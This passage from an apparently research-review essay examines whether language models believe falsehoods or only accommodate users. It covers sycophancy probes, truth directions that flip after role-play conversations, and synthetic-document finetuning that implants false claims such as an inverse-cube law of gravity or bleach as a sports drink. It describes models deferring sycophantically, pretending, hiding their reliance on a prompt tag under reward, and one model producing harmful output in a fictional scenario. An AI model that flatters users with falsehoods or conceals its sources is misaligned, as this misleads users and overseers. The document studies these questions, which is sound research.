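Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt. That is partly right, but the final layer already leaned towards the suggested answer, on average, before the model had written anything. The researchers also sorted the cases by their final answers, so each curve had to end on the side of its group's answer. The curves are more informative about where the model started and how gradually it moved.

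If the model moves gradually toward the suggested answer, it may have persuaded itself and falsely believe the claim by the end. An abrupt move looks more like going along with the user. When the researchers classified the sycophantic reasoning on questions with a correct answer, they most often found text that supported a different answer, or none, and then suddenly concluded with the suggested one. If a model lists several facts about Canberra's parliament and then says that the capital is Sydney, its reasoning hasn't led it to that belief.

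### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

A model that agrees with everyone might have a single internal tendency to agree, whether the user is right or wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing agreement with true and false claims. If the model repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 6, the agreement is genuine, but if it repeats a claim that the answer is 5, the agreement is sycophantic. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, which rules out most cases of ignorance.

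The researchers computed a direction for each kind of agreement and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the similarity was about 0.99, so the model had a general signal for agreement. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Adding the sycophantic direction to the activations raised sycophantic agreement by an average of 17 points across layers and changed the other behaviours they measured by about 1 point at most.

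The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the user's claim is true, so the later layers may just be detecting a false claim. That would still suit the hoped-for test, because a model that is accommodating the user should agree while marking the claim as false. A bigger problem is that the researchers presumably supplied the sycophantic replies themselves, since Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with false claims in this dataset without steering. A model may detect a mistake in a reply someone else wrote for it, even if it wouldn't have detected the mistake while making it.

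Tests with harder questions about popular misconceptions partly address this concern. Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation in half of its replies, and steering still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour measured. But the researchers didn't check whether the model knew the right answers to these questions.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, a model corrected a false claim or declined to take a side on a matter of opinion, and the user then pushed back. They trained probes to detect whether the model gave in, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the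 scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

In Gemma, the same direction works for both facts and opinions. It more likely marks giving in than falsehood, because an opinion isn't a factual error. Pandey's signal instead marks whether the user is wrong, regardless of what the model then does. Only a signal that marks the user's error can help identify accommodation, because a model that has been persuaded also gives in.

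### A factuality direction that flips

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a mark keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model, mainly Gemma 3 27B, each question with both answers. They fitted a classifier to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from false ones.

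Their first classifier scored false answers as factual when the model was given a short prompt saying that it was opposite day, with an instruction to give the opposite of every real answer and two examples. The classifier may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

The researchers therefore fitted a new classifier on plain and opposite-day questions together, always labelling the answers by the real facts. The classifier had to rely on something that tracked the truth even when the expected answer was reversed. This control is useful for detecting accommodation, because an accommodating model also says what the conversation calls for instead of what is true.

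To measure how well the classifier worked at each point in a conversation, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the false answer −2, a difference of 5. For another question, the factual answer scores −1 and the false answer 2, a difference of −3. The margin is the sum of these differences, 2. A clearly positive margin means that the model still represents factual answers as factual, and a negative margin means that it now represents false answers as factual.

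Lampinen and colleagues replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin had turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's accuracy changed similarly.

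| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not applicable | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because the "factual" answers about consciousness assume that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version also showed the flip, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, so larger models may be more affected. The researchers tested only a few conversations.

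Explicit fiction shifted the margin much less than the conversations did. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious.

These results undermine the test. After the chakras conversation, Gemma gave false answers that its activations marked as factual, the pattern that was supposed to indicate misbelief. Lampinen and colleagues also found a direction whose effect on behaviour changed. It pushed Gemma towards "yes" with an empty context, but towards "no" on questions about chakras after that conversation.

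### A changed belief or truth within a role

The flip may have happened because the conversation changed what the model believes, at least until the conversation ends, or because the direction tracks what is true within the role the model is playing.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation in terms of roles. They had Gemma process an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Gemma's representations flipped each time the speaker changed. No single believer would change its mind at every turn, so this is good evidence against a lasting change of belief. Someone who ascribes beliefs to personas could still say that Gemma alternates between representing two believers.

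Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that Gemma's representations changed in similar ways whether Gemma or another model had written its side of the conversation. But in both cases the earlier replies are text in Gemma's context, so replies written by another model could change its beliefs just as easily. The weak effect of stories fits both explanations. A story isn't evidence that its events happened, so a believer should ignore it, and a model that writes a story is playing the author, who is outside the story. The stability of general facts is also unsurprising, because someone who comes to believe in chakras has no reason to change her mind about whether sound travels in a vacuum.

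Another result is harder to interpret. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its answers. The model's scripted reply criticised those answers. The margin for questions about chakras then moved a good part of the way back, but not all the way. If the model had only been playing a role, we might expect a full recovery once the exchange ended that role. But the critic is also a role, and its criticisms would give even a sincere believer reasons to change her mind.

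A better test would end the role without arguing against its claims. Suppose a model has spent a long conversation playing a travel agent who insists that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the user then says the game is over. If the model was only playing a role, the mark on "Sydney is the capital" should return to false. If the conversation changed the model's belief, the mark should stay true until someone gives the model a reason to revise that belief.

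Researchers could also keep the role fixed and vary the evidence, as in the pushback tests. A belief should depend on how credible the evidence is, whereas a marker of what is true within the role should depend mainly on what the character thinks.

The opposite-day control suggests another experiment. Researchers could label a model's answers in many different role-plays as true or false according to the real facts, train a linear classifier on the model's activations, and test it on new roles. If the classifier still distinguished true answers from false ones, and altering the direction it used changed the model's answers after the role-play ended, the model had presumably kept track of the facts throughout. Failure would be less informative, because the model might keep track of the facts in a way that a linear classifier can't detect.

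Lampinen and colleagues couldn't settle the matter by intervening on the direction that flipped, because they read the activations after supplying the answer, too late for those activations to have produced it. They add that the question might shift the role the model is playing. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, however, the historical figures' false claims moved only slightly towards true, so not every role flips a model's representations.

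### Registering an error without an audience

Shapira and colleagues found that models deferred to the user about as much when only a private grader would see the answer. This seems to conflict with the finding that a model can register that the user is wrong and still agree with her. The obvious explanation for that behaviour is that agreement pleases the user, but then the model should correct the error when she won't see the answer.

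Both can be true if the model defers out of habit, regardless of who will read the reply. This would still be accommodation, with an error signal that is present but too weak to override the habit.

They can also both be true if the model is updating its belief. Suppose a friend who knows Australia well tells you its capital is Sydney. You may first think she is wrong but end up believing her because she is usually right about Australia. Similarly, an error signal might show only that the user's claim conflicts with what the model learned in training, before the model weighs one against the other. Registering an error is therefore not enough for accommodation, which also requires the model to still treat the claim as false when it answers.

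Researchers could distinguish habit from updating by repeating Shapira and colleagues' experiment with sources of varying reliability and measuring the error signal each time. If the model is updating, the signal on "Sydney is the capital" should weaken as the source becomes more reliable. If the model is only accommodating the source out of habit, the signal should stay strong even when the model's output agrees.

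Small open models may not be good subjects for this experiment, because it is unclear how much a source's reliability affects their answers. Wang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether users described themselves as beginners or experts, and Llama's activations hardly differed between the two. In the study by Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, answering without reasoning, abandoned 38 per cent of its correct answers after a user's suggestion and 84 per cent after a Stanford professor's. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned about half in both cases.

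The apparent conflict may also arise because the studies used different models. Shapira and colleagues studied deference mainly in closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Pandey needed open models to read and alter their activations. A researcher could repeat the private-grader experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, which follows instructions well enough for the experiment to be meaningful, and record the error signal each time the model defers. Because the model deferred only 3.5 per cent of the time in Pandey's test, the researcher would need several thousand questions to collect enough cases.

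## False facts implanted by training, and models told to pretend

If a model says Sydney is Australia's capital and two tests give different results on whether it believes this, nobody can tell which test is wrong, because there is no independent record of what the model believes. Medical laboratories handle a similar problem by running a test on samples whose contents they already know. A positive control contains the substance the test is supposed to detect, and a negative control doesn't.

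The closest thing to a positive control for false belief is a model that researchers have trained on thousands of documents asserting a falsehood. If models have beliefs at all, most of those beliefs presumably come from training on text, and here the researchers know which text caused the error. The negative control is a model told to pretend that the falsehood is true. Both controls are weaker than a laboratory sample, because the researchers know only what they did to the model and are still trying to find out whether the training produced a belief. But a test that gives the same result for both models is probably not measuring belief.

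### Documents from an invented world

The usual way to implant a falsehood is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which means further training on generated documents that all treat the falsehood as true. Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic developed the procedure, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it. To make a model believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they would

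1. write several paragraphs about a world in which bakers use 450°F, including their reasons and some consequences,
2. have a language model write and revise about 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents from that world,
3. put the same short marker at the top of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages,
4. train the model to predict all this text, except for the marker.

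Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model tends to mention oven temperatures when nobody has asked. The documents for one falsehood total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. None of them is a chatbot conversation, so if the model later gives a user 450°F as the oven temperature, the claim has carried over from one kind of text to another.

The first version came with four tests for belief. The model answered a multiple-choice question that offered the false answer but not the true one, another that offered both, and an open question on the topic. It also compared the true and false claims side by side and reasoned about which was right. The first test is poor. Models picked the false answer about half the time even for absurd claims they had not yet been trained on, apparently because the wording of the question hinted at it. All four tests also raise the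 topic directly, so a model that had only learned to repeat the claim when asked could do well on them.

### Twenty-four falsehoods and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues studied belief depth, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and challenge, and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent genuine knowledge. They chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

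| Grade | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
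| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

They implanted each falsehood in Llama 3.3 70B by SDF and compared the result with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that alters selected weights so that the model associates a subject (e.g. the temperature for baking a cake) with a new object (450°F).

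To see whether the models used the claims, the researchers set tasks that didn't mention them. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Editing mostly failed these tests, often implanting one consequence of a claim and missing the rest. Prompting and SDF both did well, though they did less well with egregious claims on practical tasks such as writing code. Training on the false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting and SDF gave the same results on open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

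So, as the objection from supposition predicts, neither use in related tasks nor consistency across languages distinguishes a model trained on a falsehood from one that has only read it in the prompt.

The scoring may also make both methods look more effective than they are. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one, and the researchers left out answers it judged ambiguous. If four answers out of ten fit the false world, one fits the true world and five are ambiguous, the score is 80 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the answers clearly fit the false world.

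The two methods differed much more under scrutiny. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe", using common sense and first principles. In another, Claude argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The SDF-trained models kept most of their false claims in both tests, apart from some of the egregious ones, and often argued back, citing details from the invented world. The prompted models gave up their claims far more often.

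Giving a trained model more time to think made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing, and had it look critically for contradictions in up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, then settled on 450°F anyway. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little incentive to question what they already believe. If so, a claim's surviving long reasoning is weak evidence that the model believes it, because a claim the model never seriously examined would survive too.

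The standard probe also failed to separate the methods. The researchers trained it on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and then applied it to the implanted claims. Under both prompting and SDF, the probe usually marked the false version as true and the true version as false for all but the most egregious claims. Truth directions can also flip during role-play, so it isn't very surprising that a convincing system prompt flips them.

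Slocum and colleagues tested a second probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in the model, added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify statements about the remaining one. This test was harder because the implanted truths meant that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which topics came from synthetic documents. The probe still detected most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted by SDF, it missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

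A claim the probe caught is not necessarily one the model disbelieved. The researchers found that the probe responded to some features related to how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe also responded to features that are active on hypothetical scenarios. Perhaps the model stores some implanted claims partly as suppositions, or perhaps the documents just read a little like thought experiments.

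On nearly every test, training implanted a false claim more successfully when the untrained model gave the false answer a higher probability. Differences in that probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. Slocum and colleagues write in their summary that SDF "often (but not always) implants genuine beliefs". The word "genuine" goes further than their measurements support, but their results show that some implanted claims are hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge by any of these tests.

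### Using a law of gravity and rejecting it

The model with the false law of gravity was one of those that Slocum and colleagues trained. Newton's law makes the gravitational force between two bodies inversely proportional to the square of the distance r between them, and the implanted law makes it inversely proportional to the cube:

Newton: F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Implanted: F = G·m₁·m₂ / r³

If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under Newton's law and to an eighth under the implanted inverse-cube law. The model used the implanted law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated this law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the mistake.

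Asking a model to find a mistake implies that there is one, which would make any reader more suspicious. This can't fully explain the result, because models trained on more plausible falsehoods received the same request and typically failed to find theirs. The gravity model must have had something to check the text against, presumably Newton's law, which it had seen many times in pretraining and which training on 40,000 documents had not erased. Both laws seem to be available to it, and which one it uses depends on the task.

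The model doesn't seem to have been pretending. A pretender would also drop the claim when invited to criticise it, but the model had not been told to pretend, and nothing in an ordinary physics problem invites pretence. A closer comparison may be someone who has moved to a country where people drive on the left. She can spot a car on the wrong side at once and still look the wrong way when she steps off the kerb. We wouldn't say that she is pretending, and it would be odd to say that she believes cars come from the left.

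Theories of belief give different answers here. The claim guides calculations, so it meets at least part of the use criterion. But it lacks Van Leeuwen's independence of practical setting, because a belief about gravity should also matter when the model checks a text about gravity. "In-between case" still seems the best description, since a plain yes or no would mislead people. A teacher who heard that the model believed in the inverse cube would wrongly expect it to miss the error in a pupil's essay. It would be a worse mistake for an engineer to trust the model's calculations after hearing that it didn't.

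Even if a model rejects a claim, the claim may still affect its other answers. A tester who had only asked this model to criticise the inverse-cube law would have concluded that it knew the correct physics.

### Told to pretend

A sceptic who repeated the first four tests found that a model told to pretend could easily pass them. The sceptic first trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly, after which it gave the false answer between half and four-fifths of the time, depending on the test. A copy without this training, given a system prompt to pretend that the claim was true and answer every question accordingly, gave the false answer every time on all four tests. Adding a warning that the model had been finetuned on something false, or a statement of the true fact, barely changed the result.

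Passing those four tests is therefore not enough to show that a model believes something. They don't even rank the two models sensibly, since the model told to pretend did better than the one trained on the falsehood.

Slocum and colleagues ran the same pretence control on their own falsehoods. The pretending model again did well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that included the true answer. When they also instructed it to scrutinise its reasoning, it did poorly, whereas the SDF models still did well. They take this as evidence that the SDF models weren't simply pretending.

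The sceptic's pretender had survived a similar challenge, so the outcome may depend on how the instructions are combined. If a model is told to pretend and then told to say what it really believes, it can't follow both instructions. A model that drops the claim has followed the second one. If the first had been more forceful ("keep this up even if someone asks what you really think"), the model would probably have kept pretending. The scrutiny test can detect a model that stops pretending when asked, but a model that keeps pretending could pass it. Models with thorough character training similarly defend claims they hardly represent as true.

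One objection to the pretence control is that it uses the tests unfairly. A pregnancy test works well even though someone could get a false positive by adding hormones to the sample. Likewise, models normally answer a straight question with what they take to be true, so the tests may be reliable as long as nobody has told the model to do otherwise. The sceptic accepts this for models in ordinary use and worries mainly about attempts to implant beliefs. Models sometimes respond to a flat statement of something implausible by playing along, so a technique could seem to implant a belief when it has only taught the model to pretend.

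The reply is a good one for errors in ordinary conversation, but the person reading the answer may not know what the model has been told. Companies write system prompts that users never see, and the user's earlier messages may have started a story. Repeating the question in a neutral condition addresses both possibilities.

Slocum and colleagues also tried training a model to pretend. They finetuned it on conversations whose system prompt gave the false story, labelled it as false, and told the model to act as if it were true. The model stopped giving the false answers when they removed the system prompt. This suggests that it pretended only when instructed to, which is the best available reason to trust the neutral condition as a check on pretence. However, when they put the same instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations, training implanted some of the falsehoods anyway.

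A warning without an instruction to pretend had much less effect. The researchers labelled every training document as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false, and in another version they listed the false parts. Models could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, but they still absorbed all but the egregious claims about as well as they did without the warning. It also made no difference whether the documents credited their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody.

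If these are beliefs, they aren't very reasonable. Lewis's interpreter expects people to discount a source that is labelled as false. But people also remember rumours and forget who debunked them, and we don't deny that they believe the rumours. The results suggest that we can infer little about whether a model ended up with a belief from its insensitivity to evidence during training.

### Would a pretender do harm?

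The same sceptic looked for a test that would distinguish pretence from belief. Chatbots are trained to avoid harming users, so a model that was only pretending to accept a claim might stop when acting on it would hurt someone. A model that believed the claim wouldn't recognise the harm and would carry on. This resembles the earlier idea of testing how a model acts when a mistake would have serious consequences, but uses a consequence the model has been trained to avoid.

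The false claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces the salts lost in sweat. After training Llama 3.3 70B on another 10,000 documents, the sceptic posed as a dehydrated user who planned to drink undiluted bleach for energy. The trained model, the prompted models and the pretender nearly all declined to recommend it. The pretender scored highest, at about 20 per cent, so the test again ranked the controls in the wrong order.

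This doesn't refute the harm test, because the training may have failed. The bleach model also scored low on open questions and on comparing the two versions, and a model that believed the claim should pass both easily. One reader suggested that the model that wrote the documents had been uncomfortable with the task, and that some documents never stated the claim or went on to contradict it. The same reader proposed using a claim that is harmless by itself and dangerous only in combination with something else, so that nobody writing or reading the documents would have a reason to object. A model that believed uranium was lighter than air might tell a user she could safely jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

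Even with a better falsehood, we would still have to assume that models won't do harm while pretending, and the sceptic found a counterexample. DeepSeek's R1 received a scenario with a note that it was fictional. R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning and still produced harmful output. It had only basic training against harm, so a more cautious model might have stopped.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* describes a result that fits the harm test better. The documents in that experiment stated that Qwen3 believes some claim although the claim is false. The finetuned model then acted on the claim moderately often when this was harmless, but much less often when it would have harmed the user, as one would expect of a model playing a character whose belief it recognizes as false. For the harm test to work, a model that had learned the claim as plain truth would also have to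 keep acting on it when the consequences were harmful. Until someone shows that, a refusal to recommend something dangerous could come from caution about the subject, whether or not the model believes the claim.

### Counting only claims the model presents as its own

SDF requires a new round of training for every falsehood. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, describes an attempt to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. The model was trained on documents about thousands of different falsehoods, and each document followed a tag containing the falsehood it was about.

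The ordinary tests are not enough here, because a model can follow the tag without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as a belief only if it acted on the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the tag or the prompt. In one test of an untrained Qwen3-8B, 30 per cent of answers followed the tag, but only 8 per cent did so without naming it as the source.

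On simple questions about falsehoods that were new to the model, the rate of uncited belief rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after training on 10,000 other falsehoods. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model first wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this, then took the year to be 2023 and calculated 28 years.

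Leaving out the source is some evidence that a claim has become the model's own, because it rules out the most obvious kind of compliance, in which the model's answer states that it is following the provided facts. But a person who names her source may still believe what it says. A traveller who tells you that the museum closes at five "according to the guidebook" isn't expressing doubt. The trained models cited the prompt most often for events after their training data ended, for which the prompt was their only source.

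The result for the larger Qwen3.6-27B depends heavily on this choice. After similar training, it acted on about 90 per cent of the falsehoods, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger interpret most of its apparent belief as following the tag. The model might also be better at keeping track of where a claim came from, which would be a poor reason to credit it with fewer beliefs.

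The judging is also imperfect. One published example of belief without citation contains the words "as per the given account", a phrase the criterion is supposed to exclude. The user's question had mentioned an account, so the model may only have been echoing her.

The effect looked smaller when users pushed back. In each conversation, the user first said that the claim contradicted reliable sources and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. By the end, the untrained Qwen3-8B still asserted the falsehood in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the specially trained version in 47 per cent. Models trained by SDF on a single falsehood kept asserting it more often. Since a believer might reasonably defer to authoritative references, the ordering of the three models is more informative than the percentages.

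Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the tag without mentioning it. This raised the share of pushback it withstood to 55 per cent. They warn that the gain is hard to interpret because the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief. A model could earn the reward by learning not to mention the tag, with no change in what it believes. They tested the model on different questions, which rules out memorised answers but not a general habit of leaving the tag unmentioned. The same caution applies to any company that trains its models to maintain their claims under pushback and then cites this as evidence that the models believe them.

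### Reading activations for words like "false"

To get evidence that the reward hadn't directly shaped, Sutradhar and Roger looked inside the models with a Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens, with an extra step that translates the activations h at layer l into the form the last layer uses:

p_l = softmax(W · Norm(J_l · h_l))

The matrix J_l approximates how a change at layer l would affect the final layer. The researchers counted how many of the lens's ten most probable tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The idea is that when a model repeats something it takes to be false, the lens will rank such words highly even if the model never writes them. The table gives the average count per layer, over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, when the model has just finished reading the tag.

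| Model | Claim in the tag | Words like "false" in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | False | 0.534 |
| Untrained | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one falsehood | That falsehood | 0.006 |
| SDF on one falsehood | Other models' falsehoods | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

The lens readout distinguishes a model that has learned a falsehood from one that is only reading it, and the fourth row shows that an SDF model still produces signs of objection to falsehoods it hasn't learned. The standard probe used by Slocum and colleagues couldn't distinguish prompting from SDF. The two results may differ because their prompts were the most convincing that Claude could write, while the untrained Qwen model was given only a bare sentence in a tag. A very persuasive prompt might also weaken the signs of objection in the lens readout.

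A low count could also mean that training had damaged the model's sensitivity to falsehood, and to some extent it had. False statements placed in the system prompt without the tag produced a count of 1.74 in the untrained model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the models trained to believe the tag. To check that the lens still worked, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new one to each trained model and got the same results. But they couldn't show that a low count always goes with a firmer belief. Claims with more falsity words were easier to dislodge in the model that had received the extra rewards (a rank correlation of −0.37), but there was no relationship in the model trained without those rewards.

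The lens also measures disbelief more directly than belief. If a model has no view about a claim, for example a claim about events after its training data ended, it has no reason to prepare the word "false", so its count of that word could be low too. A high count is therefore useful evidence of accommodation, but a low count could reflect either a false belief or a guess.

### Which tests separate the controls

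The studies together allow a rough comparison between models trained on a reasonably plausible falsehood and models that only had it in their prompt.

| Test | Trained on the falsehood | Falsehood in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Repeats it | Usually repeats it |
| Related tasks and inferences | Uses it | Uses it |
| Other languages | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| Standard truth probe | Marked as true | Marked as true |
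| Instruction to say what it really believes | Mostly keeps it | Often drops it |
| Several turns of argument | Mostly keeps it | Often drops it |
| Jacobian lens | Few words like "false" | Many, in one 8B model |
| Neutral condition | Keeps it | Returns to the truth |

The test in the last row is the simplest and most reliable, because removing the prompt removes the pretence. It doesn't work for a belief that exists only within one conversation. For those cases, scrutiny is the best behavioural test on the list, though an obedient model may treat "say what you really believe" as another instruction.

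Egregious falsehoods don't fit the table well. Models trained on them fail several tests that other trained models pass, either because the training didn't produce a belief or because the belief it produced conflicts with too much else. The gravity model suggests that both explanations can be partly true.

A commenter on the early SDF work proposed a stricter test. Researchers would teach a model 100 falsehoods, train it to tell 50 of them from true statements, and check whether it could then pick out the other 50. If it could, it had kept some trace of which claims were false. The test would catch a model that had been hiding its disbelief, but it has the same weakness as the second probe of Slocum and colleagues, since the trace might only be a memory of what the synthetic documents sounded like.

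### From implanted errors to ordinary ones

When a model learns from ordinary training text that Sydney is Australia's capital, that text contains atlases as well as mistakes, whereas SDF documents all agree with each other. Slocum and colleagues found that this agreement was one of the most important factors in implanting false facts. False answers typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and few popular misconceptions have that much consistent support.

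Implanted claims also come with a detailed story that explains them, and the documents present them from many angles. When the researchers instead trained models on paraphrases of a single text, the models answered direct questions about as well but were worse at applying the claim elsewhere. Many ordinary errors are probably more like the claims learned from paraphrases. If a model has read the bare sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a few hundred times and nothing about embassies or parliament, it may give the wrong capital in every neutral conversation and still place the embassies in Canberra. Its belief would look shallow compared with a well-implanted falsehood, but that wouldn't show that the model was pretending.

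Implanting false facts has side effects that ordinary learning may not have. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model put the drug's trial results into the plot. The marker and web pages reduce such intrusions but don't eliminate them. Models asked what false information they had recently learned sometimes named the implanted topic, but they named it about as often when asked what true information they had learned, so they had noticed the topic without recognizing that the information was false.

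Sutradhar and Roger found that training models by SDF on a single falsehood also raised the probability they gave to invented things being real, such as a mineral called "orrenite". The average rose from less than 1 per cent in the untrained model to 34 per cent in the trained ones, while the probabilities for real things hardly changed. So part of what looks like belief in one implanted claim may be a general tendency to accept unfamiliar claims, which testers should check for by including unrelated falsehoods. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports something similar in Llama models, using probes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe results for related claims shifted in the expected direction, but the results for unrelated claims also shifted when they should have stayed the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the results for unrelated claims mostly stayed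 the same, though those for related claims didn't always change much.

In one respect, ordinary errors may be easier to count as false beliefs. Most implanted falsehoods have to replace something the model already knows, and the original fact resurfaces under scrutiny. A model that never learned that Canberra is Australia's capital has no such fact to return to. Its error is closer to the claims about events after the training data ended, which the second probe couldn't distinguish from genuine knowledge.

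Neither control represents a guess, which limits how far the results generalize. A model that is guessing might drop its answer under scrutiny, as a pretending model does, and produce few words like "false", as a believing model does. It would also give its wrong answer when nobody has told it to pretend. Researchers could add a third control by asking a model about something that can't be in its training text, such as the capital of a country they have just invented, and recording how its answers vary and how readily it gives them up. An ordinary error that behaves like an implanted claim and unlike these guesses would be a much better candidate for a false belief than one that had only passed the tests for pretence.

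## Diagnosing a single error

Someone who catches a chatbot in a mistake usually has only one reply to examine and no record of the model's training data, but they can ask the question again under other conditions. It makes sense to start with the neutral condition, because that comparison rules out more rival explanations than any other.

### Asking again without the hint

If a model answered "Sydney" after the user suggested it, a tester should ask the same model the question without the suggestion in about 20 new conversations. The tester should turn off any memory of earlier conversations and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

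*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. Three Chinese models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", first to the bare question and then to a version in which the user said which answer she believed. The researchers coded each pair of answers as a transition, such as "correct to incorrect".

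If a model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one after a user's remark, it was able to produce the correct answer before the remark. A model that was nearly sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should stay fairly sure after one unsupported remark, so a switch to "Sydney" suggests that the model is accommodating the user or giving too much weight to the context.

A model that goes from uncertain to incorrect had not settled on the right answer before the user's remark. If it was evenly divided between Sydney and Canberra, and users are three times as likely to suggest a city when it is the right answer, a user's suggestion of Sydney should make it 75 per cent sure of Sydney, so taking the user's word is reasonable. The answer is a guess influenced by the user. For the trained model to have a false belief, the answer should be wrong in the neutral condition too.

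Answers of "Uncertain" were much easier to shift. Liu and colleagues repeated 100 of the questions ten times. When the models reasoned before answering, they changed about 5 to 6 per cent of their correct answers to the user's wrong answer, compared with 21 per cent of "Uncertain" answers for DeepSeek, 34 per cent for Doubao and 40 per cent for Qwen. Deference explains only part of this, because a model that stops answering "Uncertain" and picks at random will be wrong half the time.

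The table gives the share of wrong answers on the full set of questions.

| Model | No opinion stated | User states the wrong answer | User states the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.6% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | 21.0% | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| Doubao | 12.5% | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 29.3% | 41.4% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 19.9% | 26.9% | 18.5% |
| Doubao, with reasoning | 21.1% | 31.1% | 21.8% |

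DeepSeek's errors without reasoning don't fit deference to the user, even though it changed 12 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones after a mistaken user gave an opinion. It gave about as many wrong answers whichever side the user took, and a deferential model should have done better when the user was right. Without reasoning, all three models became more accurate, by 4.5 to 9.9 points, when the true answer was "No" and the user wrongly said "Yes". Any stated opinion seems to have pushed them towards "No".

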